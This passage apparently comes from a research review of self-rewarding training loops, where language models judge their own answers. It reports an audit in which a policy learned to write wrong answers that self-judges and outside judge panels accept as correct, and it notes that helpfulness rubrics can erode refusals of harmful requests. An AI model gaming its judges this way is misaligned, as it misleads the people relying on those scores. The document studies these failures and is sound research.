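Only 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, even though it recognised nearly every correct answer. After training, the difference between its true positive rate and false positive rate had shrunk from 0.31 to 0.06. With 94% of answers accepted and 20% correct, this difference implies that the judge accepted about 93% of wrong answers. Its approval had become almost useless for identifying correct answers, since about 21% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 20% of all answers.

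Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's performance:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, in which case it equals the share of wrong answers. It can therefore reach 80 points at 20% accuracy (the audit found 74), but only 5 points at 95% accuracy. But this limit depends on the policy's current accuracy, so it offers little protection if training also makes the answers worse.

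The problem also occurred with larger models. The table shows results, in per cent, on a subset of 128 questions. In each row, the same model is both policy and judge.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers accepted before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0 | 15.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| 4B | 30.5 | 29.9 | 65.2 | 90.9 |
| 8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| 14B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 60.8 | 92.2 |

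The 8-billion-parameter judge was the best of the four at rejecting wrong answers before training, yet it ended with the highest pass rate.

To check whether DPO alone had caused the inflation, a control run used the true answers as the reward and kept the rest of the method the same. The inflation did not appear, so it came from the judge's labels. The audit therefore shows that a self-judge's scores can indicate large progress when there is none. But accuracy did not rise in the control run either, even with perfect labels, so the audit does not show that a better judge would have produced progress.

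### The wrong answers convince other judges too

Other models also accepted many of the policy's new wrong answers, which suggests that the policy had not just found a quirk of one judge. When Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B joined Qwen3-4B on a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. In the 55% run, the panel would have accepted 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the policy's own family, accepted 77%.

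These judges had not taken part in the training, so their standards had not drifted. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that language models in general rate as plausible. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it is harder to detect than drift because checking the answers with another model gives false reassurance.

Training against the whole panel did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%. Replacing the self-judge with Llama alone helped somewhat but left a 40-point gap between pass rate and accuracy.

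The effect varied more when Gemma 3 12B was the policy. In five runs of the same loop with different random seeds, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A team that trained only once could easily have missed the effect or overestimated how consistently it occurs.

### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when unsure had little effect. On the 128-question subset, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training. The audit then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution, compare that solution with the given answer, and accept only if they matched. The judge's false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

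This works because an independent solver accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked on them properly, so on average it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge that was only told to recompute accepted 71.9%, so it was not working independently. On the earlier coat question, a judge that first reads a fluent argument for £80 may accept it, whereas having already written £75 would give it an answer to check the argument against.

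Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished solving worked equally well, with false-positive rates of about 1% on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers. The audit also used this version as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same questions. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat.

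Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than the order of the steps. In the Gemma runs, the independent solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256 for its whole verdict. Chen and colleagues also found that judges did better with more reasoning.

The remedy also needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, the audit drew 16 solutions from Qwen3-1.7B and selected the ones each judge rated highest. An 8-billion-parameter judge overstated the success rate of its selections by 38 points, or by 23 if it committed to its own solution first. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, committing first raised the overstatement from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy also has no obvious equivalent for essays, where the judge has no single answer to commit to.

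### How general the audit's result is

The audit deliberately made the task hard for the policy by turning off its usual reasoning and requiring its working and final answer in a fixed format. As a result, a model that can solve 93% of the problems got only about 20% right. This low accuracy left plenty of room for the gap to grow, and the format kept the policy from using the ability that a good reward might have reinforced. With reasoning on, the same model would have started close to the accuracy at which the gap must be small. The audit found no hacking on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so using a judge without an answer key does not always lead to hacking.

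Rentschler and Roberts got a very different result on the same benchmark by letting the policy write out its solutions. The current version of the policy acted as the judge, reading the full solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when a program rewarded correct answers. This result, averaged over six runs, is strong evidence for step 2, at least on problems that the model can already solve if it works carefully.

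With further training, the reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed. Solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer and stated that they were correct. Using a panel of four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Freezing the judge instead of letting it change with the policy had made little difference during the earlier gains, so drift is probably not the main explanation.

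Giving the judge the true answers to a small share of the training prompts did help. With answers to 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the longer training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Stopping early would also have worked, but choosing the right moment requires checking accuracy against an answer key.

The two experiments support step 2 for a limited period and count against step 4. The audit went wrong almost at once, while Rentschler and Roberts got a large, real gain at first. In both, the judge's scores alone suggested steady improvement.

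### Moral arguments, where nobody has the answer key

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied self-judging on moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. The Google DeepMind team rewarded a small model, Gemma-4 4B, for arguing well about the dilemmas, on the theory that better arguments would lead to better judgements.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A larger model extracted each one and wrote its two duties as logical formulas. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. This left 156 dilemmas. The policy had to argue each one from five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, giving 780 prompts.

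For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers. The same model then compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 judgements. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The team turned the results into a strength $s_i$ for each answer using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1$$

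If two answers are equally strong and $\nu$ is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie the other 20%. The reward was an answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group. The judge's weights changed along with the policy's at every step.

Before training, the judge agreed reasonably well with people. On 15,000 pairs of arguments with human quality ratings, it picked the one people preferred in 78.5% of the cases where its verdict stayed the same after the arguments were swapped. A model with 31 billion parameters scored 80.4%. But the small judge failed to reach a stable verdict on 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the large one. The small judge's accuracy was 93.3% where people had a strong preference and 55.0% where they were nearly indifferent. Eight answers by one model to the same prompt may often be this close in quality.

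As training progressed, the policy used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and gave less space to concessions. This happened under all five frameworks, so the policy had picked up a style rather than a moral theory. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty, which could not prevent all eight answers from growing together.

The team then tested the model on three outside benchmarks. MoralChoice tests decisions in short scenarios, ELEPHANT contains real requests for personal advice, and MORABLES tests whether a model can identify the moral of a fable. All figures are percentages.

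| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, decision changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| ELEPHANT, advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| ELEPHANT, advice accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| ELEPHANT, model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| MORABLES, model picks the right moral out of five | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but not more accurate. It was as likely as before to side with whoever told the story and somewhat more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise to reach, which is the one in the prompt. The results also suggest caution about methods such as SERL, which reward a judge for agreeing with its own usual preferences.

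Two of the ELEPHANT measures rely on the model's scoring of its own advice. Both measures changed in the same direction when the 31-billion-parameter model did the scoring, but the share of the untrained model's replies rated as accepting the user's framing was 54.3%, compared with 5.2% under self-scoring, so the absolute levels are unreliable. The order test, the siding measure and the fables do not need a model as judge. The 3.1-point loss on the fables is small but larger than chance variation between the questions would explain.

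The judge also drifted, becoming less consistent at comparing arguments even though the same model's answers to moral questions became steadier. On the human-rated arguments, its accuracy stayed at about 82% for pairs that it could decide both before and after training. But the share of pairs without a stable verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, which leaves less to learn from.

The study trained each version of the model only once, although two variants showed the same split between consistency and accuracy. None of the runs used a fixed or external judge, so the new style might come from rewarding argument quality in general rather than from self-judging. People did not rate the trained model's arguments, so the arguments may have improved even though the moral judgements did not.

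### A toy model of judge drift

Experiments with real language models rarely separate drift from the other problems, because nobody can measure a judge's accuracy on everything the policy might write. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a world small enough to allow this. Its 4,096 possible "responses" are sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, and each has a fixed, hidden quality. The policy and the judge are two small neural networks, and the judge starts out partly aligned with the true quality. The setup contains no language, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

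In the basic version, the judge updates on the policy's outputs after every policy update. Over five runs, the process usually went as follows:

1. In the first round, the policy moves towards sequences that the judge scores highly. Many of them really are better, so true quality rises sharply.
2. The policy concentrates on fewer and fewer sequences, and by the third round it produces nearly the same output every time.
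3. The judge now learns from that narrow range only. Its scores for the 4,096 sequences as a whole match their true quality less and less well.
4. The judge's scores for the policy's outputs keep rising, while true quality barely changes.

Sarr then changed how the judge learns. In the table, alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality at the end of training.

| Judge | True quality | Alignment |
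|---|---|---|
| Updates with every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Updates once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, with corrections from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continuous access to true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge prevented drift but hardly improved the result, so drift cannot be the only reason for the plateau, even in this simple setting. Averaging several judges mainly helped one unlucky run and did not raise the best quality reached. Panels of language models similarly failed to stop reward hacking.

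Updating the judge more slowly was the most effective change that needed no true labels. Sarr suggests that this gives the policy time to explore before the judge adapts to a narrow set of outputs. He calls the version with corrections a toy form of Meta-Rewarding, but the comparison is loose because his corrections use true quality, while the meta-judge relied only on its own judgments.

Slower updates may not help a real judge as much. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an evaluator that kept training on the original policy's responses could get worse, while one that trained on the current policy's responses improved. *J-Zero* gives a likely reason: a stronger policy seldom writes obviously bad responses, so the judge needs practice with closer comparisons. J-Zero's judge could keep up with its policy and still gain accuracy because its labels came from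 how the responses were produced, not from its own scores. In Sarr's world, the judge had no independent labels unless he supplied the true ones. Without them, the next best protection was to keep the judge away from the policy's latest outputs.

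## How the methods compare

The methods use different amounts of outside help, so their scores are hard to interpret without a list of it.

| Method | Prompts | Starting data | Verdicts during training | Checkpoint selection, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Llama 2-Chat 70B, from human examples | 3,200 human answers; 1,630 evaluations filtered by human rankings | The model | Claude 2 |
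| Meta-Rewarding | The same pool | The same evaluations, added to a finished assistant model | The model, as judge and meta-judge | The researchers, by no stated rule |
| SPaR | An existing collection, with constraints added by a strong model | GPT-4o-mini's answers, judgements and revisions; none for the 70B model | A copy of the starting model | None; one pass through the data per round |
| SPIN | UltraChat200k | Answers by OpenAI's Turbo models | None; the dataset's answer always wins | – |
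| SPPO | An existing dataset | None beyond an instruction-tuned model | PairRM, trained on human preferences | – |
| SERL | Existing datasets | None beyond the Qwen3 model | The model | – |
| J-Zero | A copy of the starting model | None beyond the Qwen3 base model | A Skywork reward model that keeps training | Benchmark scores |

Only Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding, SPaR and SERL use the policy or a copy of its starting model as the judge. Help with choosing checkpoints is the easiest kind of help to overlook. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the team trained for ten epochs in each round and kept the checkpoints from the sixth, fourth, second and second epochs, but it doesn't explain these choices.

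Yang and colleagues propose a five-level scale that ranks methods by what people must keep supplying during training. At the first level, people judge every response. The second level uses reusable evaluators built from human judgements, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and the fourth uses tasks and environments that people did not design. At the fifth, the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. The scale ignores the human knowledge already in the models, so J-Zero would probably rank above Self-Rewarding, although J-Zero's judge started with far more preference data.

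### Direct comparisons

Cheng and colleagues ran several self-improvement methods themselves when they tested SPaR. One was SELF, in which a model criticises and rewrites its responses, then learns by imitating the improved versions. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on IFEval (over four scoring methods) and FollowBench.

| | Llama-3-8B, IFEval | Llama-3-8B, FollowBench | Mistral-7B, IFEval | Mistral-7B, FollowBench |
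|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| Self-rewarding | 79.3 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Meta-rewarding | 79.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 64.1 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 62.3 |
| SPaR | 81.8 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 64.7 |

SPaR comes first in every column, but the order of the other methods depends on the benchmark. SELF scores higher than both score-based methods on IFEval but lower than both on FollowBench. After three rounds on Llama, SELF reached 80.4%, just above SPaR's first-round score of 80.3%, although the paper says no other method reached that score. On Mistral, SELF also finished above SPaR's second-round score (72.0%).

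Cheng and colleagues gave the competing methods SPaR's own starting data and similar numbers of training samples, which removes a common source of unfairness. But the data suited SPaR. The prompts combine several constraints, much as IFEval's do, and the comparison does not test ordinary conversation. The score-based loops also had to train one model to both answer and grade. Cheng and colleagues report that adding the grading data lowered performance before the rounds began, so the table probably understates what those loops gained from judging themselves.

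The trained models differed less as judges than on IFEval. On LLMBar, which tests judging, the Llama versions of self-rewarding, meta-rewarding and SPaR scored 66.9%, 67.4% and 68.3%, compared with 53.8% for the original model. SPaR's lead on IFEval therefore probably comes more from how it builds preference pairs than from a better judge.

Meta-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own answers, did about as well as SPPO, which uses PairRM as an outside judge. Starting from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, Meta-Rewarding reached a length-controlled win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and its paper quotes 38.8% for SPPO. With 805 prompts, chance could easily explain that gap. The result is notable because PairRM had learned from a large set of preferences. But outside judges aren't always an advantage. When the Meta-Rewarding team replaced the model's verdicts with those of Starling-RM-34B,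 a much larger reward model, the win rate after the first round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%, below the starting rate of 25.5%. The team suspects that Starling's bias toward long answers was to blame.

On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% (95% confidence interval 26.8% to 31.2%) and self-rewarding at 27.3% (25.3% to 29.5%). The intervals mostly overlap, and self-rewarding was slightly ahead after round 3. Both methods started from the same model, which scored 20.6% originally and 24.2% after it learned to grade, before any self-judging. On MT-Bench, Meta-Rewarding rose from 8.12 to 8.29 out of ten, while self-rewarding fell to 8.03.

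### Self-rewarding as a baseline

Later papers often use the original self-rewarding loop as a baseline and report very different results. The table shows changes in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points. In each row, the team that proposed the new method also ran the baseline.

| New method | Starting model | Gain from self-rewarding | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
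| Meta-Rewarding (2024) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 19.2 |
| Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (2025) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| SERL (2025) | Qwen3-8B | −1.1 | 7.5 |

Differences in the starting models explain some of this spread, and so do differences in how carefully each paper set up its self-rewarding baseline. Meta-Rewarding gave the baseline length control and grading examples. SERL left out the grading examples, and in Self-Consistent Internal Rewards the baseline's answers nearly doubled in length. A new method's lead over self-rewarding therefore depends heavily on which version of self-rewarding it was compared with.

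Stronger starting models also improved, at least within the range that SPaR tested. Compared with the model that entered the first round, three rounds of training raised the IFEval average by 3.8 points for Llama-3-8B, 4.4 for GLM-4-9B and 2.7 for Llama-3-70B. The largest model gained the fewest points, but training removed about a sixth of each model's errors. For Mistral-7B, the weakest of the four models, it removed more than a quarter.

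All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, which are much larger, were trained with self-judging, but their developers' published accounts do not isolate its effect. For mathematics, Process-based Self-Rewarding used a training loop with whole-solution judging as its baseline. This loop slightly improved the smaller model and made the larger one worse.

### Three rewards under one training setup

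Most of these comparisons change several things at once. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, October 2026) compares three rewards that need no labels and keeps the rest of the training the same. Each run started from Qwen3.5-9B and used GRPO with four responses per prompt, the same data budget and the same small bonus for correct formatting.

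- Own judgement: a frozen copy of the starting model sees the question, the evidence and one proposed answer, and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct.
- Agreement: the most common answer wins. For free text, the frozen copy picks the response most consistent with the majority.
- Comparative evidence: for each pair of different answers, the frozen copy writes tests that would favour one over the other. It then checks them against the evidence without seeing the answers.

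The third method, which is the team's own, scores an answer $a$ by

$$V(a) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t \in T_a^+} z(t) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t \in T_a^-} z(t).$$

Here $T_a^+$ contains the $n_+$ tests that favour $a$, and $T_a^-$ contains the $n_-$ tests that favour another answer. The value $z(t)$ is 1 if the evidence satisfies test $t$ and 0 if it does not. Tests are left out if the evidence is not enough to decide whether they are satisfied.

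Suppose a speaker in a video says "Nice job", and three of the model's four answers call it praise while one calls it sarcasm. Agreement rewards the three praise answers. A yes-or-no judge might find both readings plausible and reward all four, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. Comparative evidence might produce three tests for each reading, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. If two sarcasm tests and one praise test hold, sarcasm scores $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$ and praise scores $-1/3$, so only the sarcasm answer earns the reward, regardless of how many answers chose each reading.

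The benchmarks test whether a model can identify the intention behind an action in a video (IntentQA), recognize a speaker's sentiment (MOSEI), tell whether a clip contains a joke (UR-FUNNY), and give advice that respects a preference the user mentioned earlier (PrefEval). The first and last columns give accuracy, and the middle two give F1. Results for trained models are averages over three runs.

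| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Agreement | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Own judgement | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Comparative evidence | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Training with the own-judgement reward gave higher scores than training with the agreement reward on all four benchmarks, but no gap was much larger than the variation between runs. Both rewards made the model worse at recognising jokes. Comparative evidence was clearly ahead on three benchmarks, but its lead on IntentQA was within the variation between runs.

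The large average gain on PrefEval comes from conversations where the user had only chosen an option or implied a preference. In those conversations, accuracy rose from about 40% to 80% and 84%. Where users had stated their preference outright, comparative evidence reached 61.6%, slightly below agreement at 62.3%, and scores varied by about 10 points between runs.

The same frozen model gave all the verdicts, so the experiment suggests that a model may not use all the relevant information it has learned when asked a question directly. On MOSEI, the verdicts were right in 54% of cases with one test and 69% with twelve. On UR-FUNNY, accuracy rose from 56% to 66%. These accuracies are modest, but they were enough for the policy to improve.

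Ong and colleagues also report that when the direct judge preferred a wrong answer, comparative evidence reversed the order 50% of the time on MOSEI and 43% on UR-FUNNY. These reversals show that the two signals differ, but picking between the two answers at random would also reverse about half of such errors.

It is less clear that comparing answers produced the gain. In single runs on PrefEval, tests written for each answer separately reached 68.5% and pairwise tests reached 77.8%, so most of the lead over direct judgement remained without the comparison. But on IntentQA, separate tests reached only 56.6%. The direct judge also had to reply in one word, while comparative evidence used several model calls, and the team set the number of tests separately for each benchmark. A judge that could reason before its verdict would have been a stronger baseline.

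The team still used human labels for one step, choosing the best checkpoint of every method. They tested a frozen judge with yes-or-no rewards, not the original DPO loop, whose judge changes between rounds.

In a further test, the model trained on the unlabelled test questions. Accuracy on PrefEval fell from 44.7% to 36.5% with majority voting over four samples, and to 18.3% with sixteen. On MOSEI, sixteen samples worked better than four. More votes make the label more consistent, which is harmful when the model's most common answer is wrong.

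### Why the rankings are fragile

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a language model to grade answers. If that grader and the judge used in training both give higher scores to confident, well-organised text, a policy trained to score well with the judge will also score well with the grader. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for both the reward and the final evaluation calls for a deeper analysis than they gave, though three of them compared some responses by hand. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports no human comparison of its policies' answers.

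A high win rate is also not sufficient evidence of good answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model giving the same output to every instruction could earn high win rates. This was a deliberate attack, and a self-rewarding loop would be unlikely to find the same trick by accident.

Small choices can matter as much as the differences between methods. The Meta-Rewarding paper compares the last round of the self-rewarding baseline without length control and with a fairly strong setting of it. Length control lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% but raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 35.8%, so which model is better depends on the measure. The 4-point drop in the raw rate is as large as the lead that the paper credits to the meta-judge.

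Even the starting score is uncertain. The paper uses 22.9% for the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the team's own evaluation gave 24.6%, probably because it used a different prompt template. This 1.7-point difference is more than twice Meta-Rewarding's lead over SPPO.

Similarity between training and test prompts matters too. Meta-Rewarding's training prompts are closer in meaning to AlpacaEval's prompts than to Arena-Hard's, and it gained 16.5 points on AlpacaEval and 8.5 on Arena-Hard. The benchmarks use different scales, so this is only weak evidence that some of the improvement is specific to chatbot-style requests.

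IFEval avoids grader bias because a program checks the answers. But the test is narrow, since a useless answer can satisfy every constraint the program checks. SELF scores high on IFEval and low on FollowBench, which shows that a model can satisfy such constraints well and still be poor at following instructions more broadly.

The October 2026 experiment scores MOSEI and UR-FUNNY against human labels and uses GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to grade IntentQA and PrefEval. The 6-point gains on MOSEI and UR-FUNNY are therefore better support for using comparative evidence as a reward than the 31-point gain on PrefEval.

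### Safety and honesty

A higher win rate for helpfulness implies little about safety. The five-point rubric used by Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding gives points for answering fully and none for declining a harmful request. If someone asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, a judge that applied the rubric literally would give a refusal one or two points and detailed instructions four or five. DPO would then train the model to refuse less often. A judge with earlier safety training might score the refusal higher despite the rubric, so the effect on safety has to be measured.

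Yuan and colleagues did not measure safety in the original self-rewarding experiment. They leave safety evaluation to future work and suggest using the model's own judging to score safety during training. They hope that a judge that improves each round would catch harder cases in later rounds. That depends on the judge getting better at recognising harm, but they measured only its agreement with general human rankings.

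Meta-Rewarding and SPaR started from finished assistant models, but the published results for both methods cover only helpfulness, instruction following and general ability, not whether the models still refused dangerous requests after training. This is worth checking because, in experiments on likelihood displacement, DPO on pairs of similar responses more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate, even though the training was meant to teach it to refuse.

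There is more evidence on honesty, though it is mostly indirect. SPIN's gain on TruthfulQA came from a dataset's labels rather than the model's own judgement. Having a model judge its own answers to moral dilemmas hardly changed how often it sided with the person telling the story. The clearest case of training that rewarded dishonesty is the policy that learned to declare its wrong solutions correct, although that experiment was a test of reward hacking.

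Ong and colleagues also warn that a model learning about people from its own judgements may entrench its existing assumptions, and that removing human annotators removes a chance to notice this. They did not measure whether their models' errors differed between demographic groups, and they consider such a test necessary before anyone deploys the models.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

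The three-reward experiment is a good basis for comparison because all its runs share a starting model, data budget and training algorithm. Comparing complete self-rewarding methods would also require the same prompts, grading examples and limit on answer length. Otherwise a method can win because a stronger model taught its judge, as happened to varying degrees in the published baselines.

Comparisons should also give each method the same amount of judging. Meta-Rewarding makes 77 judgements per prompt, not counting its meta-judge's comparisons, while the original self-rewarding loop makes 12. A baseline given the same compute could generate more responses or judge them more carefully. Where matching compute is impractical, reporting it would at least show how much each extra point required.

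Researchers should choose every method's checkpoints by the same rule, using data that is not in the final test. If the rule uses human labels, they should count those labels as outside help. Each method also needs several runs. In the October experiment, the own-judgement method's PrefEval scores had a standard deviation of more than 5 points across three runs, which is larger than many of the leads reported from a single run.

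Two control runs would make the results easier to interpret. One would replace the model's verdicts with correct labels, to show how much a perfect judge could achieve in the same setup. The other would use random verdicts, to show how much of any improvement comes from extra training or from learning the answer format.

Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating the policy's ability, the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the training tasks. For a self-rewarding loop, that would mean testing the policy with programs or human readers, and checking the judge in every round against independent labels on the policy's latest responses. Giving each model the same harmful requests and factual questions before and after training would show whether it became less safe or honest as it became more helpful.
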